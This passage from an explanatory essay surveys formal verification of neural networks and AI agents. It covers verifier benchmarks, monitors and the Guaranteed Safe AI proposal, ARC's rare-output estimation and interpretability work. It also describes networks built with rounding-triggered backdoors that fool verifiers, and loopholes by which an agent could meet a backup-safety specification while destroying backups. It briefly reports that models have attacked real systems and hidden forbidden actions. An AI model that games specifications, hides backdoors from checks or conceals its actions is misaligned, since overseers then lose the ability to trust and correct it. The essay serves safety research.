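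The sentence classifiers show how researchers currently work around this limit. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the result. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings, converted these to numbers too, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then proves that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

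The proof does not cover the language model that did the converting, or any rewording that falls outside the box. The verifier may also reject a good classifier because of points in the box that no sentence produces. Still, a verified classifier can serve as a filter in front of a larger system, so that at least the filter has a guarantee.

Finally, the properties in the competition are different, mostly inequalities between numbers, such as "the score for the correct class stays above the others". Bollig notes that networks which choose actions are particularly challenging to verify because their specifications usually combine arithmetic with time, as in "whenever x reaches a critical value, it soon falls below it again". The backup requirement is of this type, and it also needs a world model of the cloud provider. The competition includes some controllers that must be safe across the whole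 range of possible states, with the system's motion built into the network. Three tools solved all 12 of these instances, but the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

### Verifiers that sample

Some verifiers can handle larger networks by giving a weaker guarantee. NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, can use conformal prediction when exact methods are too slow. They run the network on n random inputs from the region and record how far each output lies from a predicted value. A new input drawn in the same way is as likely as any of the others to have the largest error, so the chance that its error exceeds all of theirs is at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 runs, the tools can therefore draw a boundary that the output for a new random input will cross with a probability of at most one in a thousand.

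This turns the tool into a form of testing, with a careful statement of what the tests show. It needs no information about the weights, and each run takes only as much computation as using the network, so it would work on a language model. But a one-in-a-million guarantee takes about a million runs, which is similar to the number the rule of three gives, and for the same reason.

Like any test result, the guarantee also does not cover rare triggers or inputs that an attacker chooses, whereas a proof over the same region would.

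One tool in the competition, SobolBox, relies almost entirely on sampling. It spreads test points evenly over the input region, searches further around the points that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound, yet the scoring rules gave them the same ten points as a proof.

On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, SobolBox answered 157 of 186 instances correctly and gave no wrong answers. However, it typically needed about 66 seconds to report, based on sampling, that a property holds. PyRAT usually proved the same property in one to three seconds on a machine of equal cost, so for networks this small, proof is faster than sampling and gives a stronger guarantee.

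Sampling missed more violations in networks with more inputs. In the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 of the 662 violations. SuperSimple found all 662 because it used the network's weights to choose a search direction. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox also declared two properties true that other tools showed to be false.

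## Does a proof about a network hold for the deployed system?

A proof about a network can be correct and still not hold for the deployed system. The verifier works with exact weights, a written property and, if the property concerns the system's effects on the world, a model of that world. The deployed system runs on hardware that rounds numbers, and its environment may not match the model.

### Rounding

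Computers store each number in a network with a fixed number of binary digits and round off whatever doesn't fit, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. In the 64-bit format, both give 1. The order in which a deployed network adds its numbers depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once, and it can even vary between runs.

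Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They use a plain sum to prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Interval arithmetic adds the numbers in one order, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The resulting interval contains the exact sum and whatever a computer gets by adding in the same order. But if the deployment allows every order, there are numbers for which the interval computed in one order misses the result of adding in another. Linear bound methods such as CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic on a plain sum, so they have the same weakness.

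The team then built networks that exploit it. In one, a unit adds 512 ones, then adds a large number such as 2²⁴, and then subtracts that number. In that order the result is 512, which is the exact answer. If the large number comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, which switches on a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. With a related sum, a network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11% when it handled them one by one.

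Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups, including β-CROWN, which the winner of VNN-COMP 2026 builds on. All ten set-ups detected the backdoor when the bad result lay inside the usual bounds. Four detected a harder version, but the team attributes this to luck. None detected either the version with 512 ones or a backdoor that responds to a number format different from the verifier's. The version with 512 ones never misbehaved in the eight environments the team tried, but the verifiers had certified it for all eight without checking any of them.

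These networks were designed to deceive. In an ordinary trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only where an output is very close to the property's limit. The result is most worrying for a customer that gets both the weights and the proof from a supplier it doesn't trust.

Practical soundness takes more computation because the verifier has to cover the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest results. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers. Simple rules, such as adding the largest first, don't always find the extremes, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

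A cruder method that takes little computation is to limit the rounding error of each sum using a standard result from numerical analysis, which holds for any order of addition. For 1,000 numbers in the 32-bit format whose absolute values total 100, the limit is about 0.006. A verifier could add such a margin at every unit, but this would loosen all its bounds, and it would have to split more cases to compensate. The operator could instead fix the number format and the order of the additions, and have the verifier follow the same order. That probably makes the network slower to run, and any change of hardware or library would require a new proof.

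Rounding also forced the organisers of VNN-COMP to change how they check counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Suppose an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99999. One tool could prove the property, another could submit the input that gives 0.99999 as a violation, and the organisers might have to call both correct. In 2026, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it in a set version of one program. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer no longer counted against tools that had proved the property. That program also rounds, so a borderline case could still give a different result on another system.

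### Writing down the property

Unlike robustness, "does no harm" has no exact formula, and even the better version of the backup requirement has loopholes. An agent could satisfy "every backup that existed before the session exists after it" by encrypting the backups and losing the key, or by changing a schedule so that the provider deletes them the next day. "Every backup can still be restored a month later" rules out both, but the agent could then fail the requirement because of a disk failure or something the staff did that month.

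An agent that does nothing during the session satisfies the first version, so the task needs its own specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) recommends keeping the two specifications separate. One lists the states the system must never enter, the other gives the goal, and the verifier checks that the system reaches the goal without entering any of those states. For cases like the failing disk, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. This is fairer to the agent, but the verifier then needs a model of how often disks fail when the agent does nothing.

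An explicit specification has the advantage that other people can read it and object, though they may still overlook a problem like the lost encryption key. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to look for outcomes that a specification allows but its writers wouldn't want.

### A car that must not hit the one in front

Other safety properties can be stated in one line. For two cars in a single lane, "no collision" means their positions stay at least one car length apart. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried to prove this for a simulated car driven by a neural network.

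The world model consists of the equations of motion and a few limits. The car in front can brake or accelerate at any rate within its physical limits, and that rate can change at any moment. The network updates its own car's controls at least every T seconds, and that car's brakes have a guaranteed minimum force. The model includes no assumption about what the other driver is likely to do.

The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car will never hit the one in front, however long the trip, if it keeps enough distance to stop in time even when the front car brakes as hard as it can. For example, suppose both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car is guaranteed only 5 m/s², and the rear car makes a decision every second. A car needs v²/2b metres to stop from speed v with braking b, which is 56.25 metres for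 the front car and 90 for the rear one. The rear car may also travel 30 metres before its next decision. The required distance, measured from the same point on each car, is therefore 90 + 30 − 56.25 + 5 = 68.75 metres. The KeYmaera X proofs took about three minutes of computing in total.

Prebet and colleagues saw no crashes in 1,000 simulated trips with the network. A second verifier then checked whether the network obeys the rule in every situation where a crash is still avoidable. It ran for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network broke the rule. The team started the simulator from points in these regions and produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking. When they made the front car brake hard, 99.6% of 1,000 trips ended in a crash.

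The fault stayed hidden in the simulator because the other cars there follow a model intended for studying traffic jams and rarely brake hard, not because the network was trying to recognise a test. The world model included the dangerous case of hard braking because it allowed everything the front car could physically do.

The team trained a smaller network with frequent emergency braking by other cars. It had no crashes in 1,000 trips behind a braking car, but by the rule of three, its true crash rate could still be as high as three per thousand. The verifier took 1.9 hours and still found 11,059 regions, and simulations started from them produced thousands of crashes.

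The world model and the simulator also differed in how the car behaved. In the simulator's original settings, the "brake" command only lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15, so it would speed up. The proof assumed that braking slows the car, so it didn't apply until the team changed the settings and trained new networks. Later, 221 simulated cars crashed even when they braked immediately, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator calculates motion in coarse time steps, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. The error was in the simulator this time, but Prebet and colleagues note that it could as easily be in the world model. A real car would also have sensor errors, which this world model leaves out.

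The proved rule is useful even for a network that fails verification, because a monitor can apply it to each action while the car drives. With a monitor that replaced forbidden actions with braking, the first network had no crashes, even behind a braking car, but its average score in ordinary traffic fell from 17.63 to 16.72. With a monitor that chose the permitted action the network ranked highest, the score didn't fall. Neither monitor's guarantee depends on the network's weights, and the same is true of the judge program that Melo and colleagues describe.

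### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to give much more capable systems this kind of protection. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not describe the whole world. Where feasible, it should also be a conservative overapproximation, which allows more than can really happen.

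Ammann largely agrees with critics that reasoning about the weights of large models is intractable, but explains that the proposal doesn't require it. Instead, a gatekeeper between the AI and the world checks each proposed action or plan. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro, a co-author of the original paper, adds that the AI would have to supply a proof with each plan, and that checking a finished proof takes little computation. The size of the network then no longer matters, but the guarantee depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

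Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, doubts that anyone can write proofs for the threats people worry about most. His main objection is that a proof applies to a simplified model and not to the world. For example, engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely. Dickson adds that a prover would need detailed data about the initial state of the world, and he expects guarantees to last for short periods at best.

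Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Likewise, the car proof holds regardless of the other driver's intentions. Martinez Suñé points out that a specification can include a probability of harm, so the approach doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero.

The car proof also shows that the objection about short periods does not hold for every system. The proof has no time limit because the car observes the road again every T seconds, and each safe decision leaves it able to make another. Where such a proof isn't feasible, Ammann suggests pairing the AI with a simple backup controller. The verifier then needs to look only a couple of steps ahead to check that the backup could still take over safely.

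Dickson and Ammann disagree most clearly about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail. Ammann would check only whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, since a virus that can't enter cells can't infect anyone. This check is still far beyond current methods, and Ammann accepts that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro would avoid the prediction by letting a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences that a safety board has approved.

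Ammann concedes the point about chatbots because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, but sees better prospects in electrical grids and supply chains. A coding agent falls in between, because its conversations are as open as a chatbot's but its commands follow a fixed format. A gatekeeper could judge the commands alone.

A commenter who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted calls the proposal "vaporware". The commenter says that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. This is unfair, since the guarantee holds only while the world behaves as modelled, and a monitor can check that. The commenter also doubts that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful, and this objection is more convincing. Prebet and colleagues originally meant one of their monitors to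 act only while traffic behaved as modelled. They had to relax this condition because, even on a single-lane road in a simulator whose rules they could read, traffic departed from the model so often that the monitor would have been off in most situations.

Dickson also asks how a user can know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the system with cryptographic signatures on tamper-resistant hardware. Signatures can show that the weights are correct, but the networks with rounding backdoors also had the correct weights, so the signed description would also have to include the number format and the order of the additions.

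### What ARIA has tried so far

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA (2025) planned to build a gatekeeper from a formal world model and safety specifications, then use it to run AI safely in physical domains such as energy. Doing so was meant to help persuade governments that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

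ARIA has since narrowed the plan. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer develop its own specialised AI, because general models were improving faster than expected. The £18 million set aside for that work went to modelling and proof tools. The programme then cancelled its second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

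Existing projects in physical domains are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain before choosing what to model. Dalrymple's leading idea for cybersecurity in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections of power grids and water systems.

ARIA gives speed as the reason for the change, not any failure of world models. But the new priority is the area where a world model is easiest to write, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs, which follow exact rules. Proofs have held up in use there. Ammann cites the verified operating-system kernel seL4, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

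### Convincing the model or covering the world

A test environment has to convince the agent that it is real, so the backup test needs invented correspondence whose details agree. A world model only has to cover everything that can happen, so a single line allowing the customer to send any message can replace all of that correspondence, and that line can't contradict anything. The agent's suspicions also don't matter, because the proof covers messages whether they look real or fake.

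This saving applies to what the agent reads. The effects of its commands are harder to leave open. If someone had written in the world model that `volumeDelete` removes only the named volume, the proof would not have covered the cascade that made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Writing that `volumeDelete` may destroy anything connected to the project would have covered it, even if the writer had never heard of the cascade.

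The loosest world model allows any command to have any effect. It takes no effort to write and is never wrong, but no agent that issues a command can be proved safe under it. To get a useful result, someone has to add claims such as "listing files never changes a backup", check each one against the provider's software, and check it again when the software changes. Most of the effort of building a world model goes into adding and checking these claims.

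In the car example, a looser world model that let the front car stop instantly would raise the required distance from 68.75 to 125 metres. The proof would still be correct, but the car would have to keep almost twice the distance. If the model instead assumed that the front car brakes no harder than 5 m/s², 35 metres would seem to be enough, and the car could crash.

The uncertainty in a loose model also grows over time. If a model gives a car's speed only to within 1 metre per second, the car's predicted position is uncertain by 10 metres after ten seconds and by 3.6 kilometres after an hour. A controller that observes the road every second never has to rely on predictions that vague, but a company that asks an AI for a one-year plan does, unless it can revise the plan along the way.

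Nobody appears to have built both a convincing test environment and a sound world model for the same agent, so there is no direct measurement of how much less work the world model takes. A world model for two cars in one lane fits on a page. For a simple microcontroller, the timing model alone took months, far longer than builders spent on a typical task in the hand-built test environments. The work of modeling a coding agent's world probably depends on how many kinds of command the agent can issue. A few dozen commands to one provider might take weeks to model, while unrestricted access to the internet may be impossible to model precisely enough to prove anything.

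A world model stays useful for longer than a test environment. Ammann expects its cost to be spread over many AI systems, because developers can reuse the same model and specification for each new one. A more capable system might recognize a reused test environment as a test, which isn't a problem for a world model. But such a system is also more likely to find an effect that the world model's writers left out.

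## Are proofs about learned systems getting cheaper?

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less work than they used to. The older benchmark for the effort involved is seL4, the verified kernel that withstood testers' attacks on a helicopter. A kernel controls what every other program on a machine may do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C in it, of which the proof covers 7,500. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand, and a computer checked it. Design, documentation, coding and proof together took about 25 person-years, though that includes a lot of research and tool-building.

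Verifying the microkernel in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) took one person-year per 300 or so lines of code, and 27 lines of proof per line of code. The paper describes a proof that the C code does what its specification requires, another that the compiled program matches the C code, and others about security, such as who can access what.

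### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about far more code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests these libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of the library.

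A fuzzer can show only that none of the inputs it tried caused a crash. The new proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, of which there are more than 10 to the power 150 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method:

1. The team turned each existing test into a specification, which requires the compiled program to exit normally on every such input, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.
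2. Claude wrote a proof in the language of the proof checker Rocq.
3. Rocq's kernel, the part of the checker that everything else relies on, checked the proof against the specification.

Rocq rejects any mistaken step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, and Claude can try again after a rejection. The specifications also took little work because somebody had already written the tests.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the project's output at a billion lines. The table uses the lower figure.

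| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
| Main property | does what its specification requires | doesn't crash on inputs under 64 MB |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | about 180 million |
| Proof per unit of code | 27 lines per line of C | about 33 lines per machine instruction |
| Time | 25 person-years, with design and coding | a few weeks |

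Fifteen people are credited on Anthropic's post. If all of them had worked on the project full time for a month, it would have taken 15 person-months. At seL4's rate of 8,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 22,500 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because a person would have looked for shorter proofs and "doesn't crash" is a much weaker property than "does what its specification requires". But even if it is off by a factor of 1,000, the saving in human labour is large.

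The computing bill is probably modest too. If we assume, for illustration, ten tokens per line of proof and $25 per million tokens, writing out the finished proofs would cost $45,000, or about $190 per entry point. Failed attempts could easily multiply that by ten or more.

OpenNET reports that Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. This is evidence of the difference between testing and proof on the same code with the same requirement. The rule of three would have understated the risk, because an attacker doesn't choose files at random.

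### What the proofs rely on

The proofs cover only the libraries' named entry points. They assume one thread, a fixed amount of memory, a program with all its code in a single file, and a model of how Linux behaves, and they don't cover hardware faults. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model than the x86 design in most servers. Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude failed to prove, so the 239 aren't everything it attempted.

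The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a whole x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. AI models produced the proof with expert guidance.

Keles is optimistic about such work but objects to calling software "formally verified" without saying which properties the proof covers. A person can easily check a bug report, but a proof depends on definitions and on models of the processor and operating system that few people will read. The seL4 proof is well regarded partly because other researchers spent years reviewing it and building on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by perhaps 1,000, and nobody can review all of it that way.

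This worry applies less to the no-crash proofs than to most, since all 239 specifications have the same simple form and share one model of the machine, which a reviewer can check once. It applies more to properties that someone has to write from scratch. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification and choosing the model become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but another of Anthropic's results supports it.

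Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The team ran over 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time and differed on around 850 programs. OpenNET says the differences were known edge cases. Even with a finished proof, the team needed testing to find out how well its formal description matched CPython.

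### What this does for the software around a model

A learned system often includes ordinary software, and the fall in the cost of proofs applies directly to that part. For example, an AI could prove that a filter between a coding agent and the cloud provider never lets a call to `volumeDelete` through. That is a statement about every possible input to a short program, much like those Claude proved about the libraries.

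If software proofs become easier to produce, world models should too, at least for agents that work mostly with software. An AI could use the provider's code to prove that the model describes each command correctly, and repeat the proofs after every update. Customers usually lack access to that code, so the provider would probably have to do this work.

Neither saving helps a developer who needs to know what the model will do, such as which backups it will treat as expired.

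### Why weights are different

A proof about human-written code can follow the programmer's plan. Suppose a library reads a file that begins with a number giving the length of the data. The programmer adds a line that rejects the file if this length exceeds the space available. The proof establishes once that the length fits, then uses that fact to show that every later line that copies the data is safe. If the programmer forgot the check, the proof fails at that point, and adding one line fixes the program without affecting the rest.

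Training produces weights without any such plan. No part of a network has a name or a stated purpose, and a single weight may affect the output for every input. If the network never outputs a certain command, the reason may be somewhere in the weights, but nobody put it there deliberately, so whoever writes the proof has no design to follow. Repairs are harder too, since retraining can change all the weights at once.

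The code that runs a network is relatively easy to verify. It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, whatever the weights are, so an AI could probably prove that it never crashes. But the weights are just data to this program, and everything people want to know about the model depends on them.

AI has made neural network verifiers easier to write, as vibecheck shows, but a verifier without information about a network's plan still has to bound every layer and split any cases that remain undecided.

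### Proofs that follow an explanation

Before he worked on the no-crash proofs, Jason Gross tried to supply the plan that networks lack. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's weights what algorithm the network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used explanations of the learned algorithm to shorten proofs about a model's performance.

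*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the proof as a program that receives the weights and an explanation and computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good result is a bound that is close to the true accuracy and takes little computation. The bound has to hold even if the explanation is poor, so a poor explanation only makes the bound too low to be useful.

Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers with a single attention layer and nothing else between input and output. The networks had to read K numbers and return the largest. If K is 4 and each number lies between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible sequences. A verifier can run the network on all of them and get its exact accuracy without understanding how it works, but this becomes infeasible for longer sequences.

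Suppose someone works out that the network attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. The verifier can then check these two steps separately. For every pair of numbers, it checks how far the larger one's attention score exceeds the smaller one's, and for every number, it checks which answer copying that number favours. This takes about 6,000 checks instead of 16.8 million.

The proof then has to combine the two halves into a guarantee. Suppose the largest number scores 5 points above each of the other three. Softmax attention then gives it a share of at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98%. If copying it favours the right answer by 1 point, and the other numbers could count against the right answer by at most 10, the right answer wins by at least 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78, whatever the other numbers are. If the difference in scores is only 2, the share can fall to 71% and the same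 calculation gives −2.2. This proof can't count those sequences as correct, although the network may well get them right.

Such sequences lower the bound. If the proof worked only when the largest number was at least 2 above all the others, it would guarantee an accuracy of 90.9%. If it needed a lead of at least 3, it would guarantee 85.3%. A longer proof could cover some of the remaining sequences and raise the bound. The required leads are invented and the percentages come from counting sequences, but the example shows the trade-off the team studied between proof length and guaranteed accuracy.

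Gross and colleagues found that understanding a network better led to more efficient proofs about it, and that they could use the tightness of a bound to grade how faithful the explanation was. They call the evidence preliminary. They had little success in shortening the part of the proof about what the network copies, and the proofs didn't teach them anything fundamentally new about the networks.

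An accuracy bound is also a different kind of guarantee than verifiers usually give. A proof that an agent handles 99.9% of jobs correctly would not rule out that it deletes backups in the remaining 0.1%.

### Errors without structure

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation of a trained network is only approximately right, because it describes a simple pattern in each table of weights but not the small leftovers that look like noise.

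Suppose the leftovers add 10,000 terms to some quantity, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically around 1 in size. A verifier that doesn't examine each term must allow for the case where they all have the same sign, which gives a total of 100 in size. Examining each term would make the proof longer, and the terms follow no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

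The errors also build up from one step of the calculation to the next, as they do in ordinary verifiers. An explanation was supposed to prevent this, and it does for the part of the network it explains.

Gross and colleagues worked with only one layer, leaving larger models and models with the other standard parts of a transformer to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* has since presented compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, which is useful for researchers but a more modest aim than certifying a system.

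### Estimating from the weights instead

One remedy Gross and colleagues suggest is to replace the worst-case proof with an estimate of the typical case. For the 10,000 leftover terms, this would mean assuming that they mostly cancel unless there is evidence that they don't.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works mainly on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. *Competing with sampling* explains that since 2025 ARC has aimed to learn more about a network's outputs than random sampling can reveal. These estimates are attractive for safety because they don't require any examples of the failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes inferring from the learned algorithm itself how often rare but unacceptable behaviour will occur.

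*Competing with sampling* attaches a detector to the network, so that the combination outputs 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 otherwise. The average output over all inputs is the probability p of a catastrophe. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* states the conjecture behind the research, the matching sampling principle: a method that works from the network's structure should be able to estimate whatever random sampling can, at least as well.

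A method can have a low average squared error on rare events and still be useless for the purpose people care about. If a failure has probability p, estimating p from N sampled runs gives an average squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero gives p². Sampling therefore does better than guessing zero only when N is larger than 1/p, which for a one-in-a-million failure means more than a million runs. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a combination lock, where the guess that it never opens is extremely accurate but doesn't help a burglar open it.

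*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two approaches on small transformers. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output. The second runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a curve to its internal values, and uses the curve to estimate how often those values would reach the level that produces the rare output. Both did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling did best, but it depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output.

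Fitted curves tend to go wrong far from the data. Suppose a unit turns on only if 20 random bits all match a pattern, which happens about once in a million inputs. Each matching bit adds 1 to the unit's total and each mismatch subtracts 1. A bell curve with the right average and spread gives a chance of roughly one in 90,000, which is 11 times too high. An estimate with that much error may be acceptable when the alternative is no estimate, but it isn't a guarantee.

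### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its clearest success so far with untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of plain feedforward networks with random weights without running them. It reports that these estimates are more accurate than sampling when the networks are wide.

Width helps because each unit in a wide random network adds up many unrelated contributions, so its total has a distribution close to a bell curve. If that curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a ReLU unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives this figure without running the network, while an estimate from 100 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.06, and one from 10,000 inputs by about 0.006. The same kind of calculation is then repeated for each layer,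 with corrections for how far the totals depart from a bell curve.

Training breaks the assumption that contributions are independent. If two units in a trained network both respond to the same one-in-a-million trigger, an estimate that treats them as independent puts the chance of both being on at one in a trillion, when it is one in a million. If the network deletes a backup only when both are on, the estimate understates the chance of deletion by a factor of a million.

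The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that the method needs an explanation to supply the fact that the two units share a trigger. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that its random problems have no structure to point out. The same is true of random networks, so the method needs no explanation for them. For trained networks, ARC hopes to identify structure as training adds it to the weights, and to give it to the estimator as advice. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

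Even very small networks are hard to analyze from their weights. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully explained. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider matching sampling with an estimate from the weights "a major research breakthrough". ARC generally regards matching sampling as easier than fully understanding a model.

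The networks in ACAS Xu have about 30 times as many parameters, and verifiers prove properties of them in seconds. The two tasks are different, so this comparison doesn't show that ARC's methods are worse. A verifier for ACAS Xu divides up a five-dimensional input space, which can't work for a language model. An estimate based on an explanation might, but there is no evidence yet that this approach works for any trained network of practical size. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's new executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" and expects the organisation to grow quickly.

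### Fewer people looking for complete explanations

Both compact proofs and ARC's estimates need explanations of trained networks, and two of the largest groups that might have supplied them have turned to other work. One of them, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it can measure progress directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

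Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey also gives two reasons unrelated to this difficulty. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text help with both problems. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors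 on these tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

These tools can't replace the explanation in a proof, which must be exact enough for a program to compute a bound from it. A description such as "the model suspects a test" may be right nine times out of ten without limiting what the model does in the remaining case. Such a description can still help a tester choose which situations to run, or alert an operator while an agent is working.

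The change of priorities doesn't show that such explanations are impossible. AI might find them where people gave up, and the success with software gives some reason for hope. An AI could propose thousands of explanations for a network, and a program could compute the bound each one supports, so nobody would have to trust the AI, just as nobody has to trust Claude's proofs about libraries.

However, this works only if a short enough proof exists. The libraries mostly had one because their programmers had reasons for believing the code was safe, and where a reason was missing, Claude could patch the code. For a trained network, the property may be false, or true only because thousands of small leftover terms happen to cancel. Better AI can speed up the search for a short proof, but it can't help if none exists. Developers might instead have to train networks so that a short proof exists, as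 they already do for some image classifiers, with some loss of accuracy.
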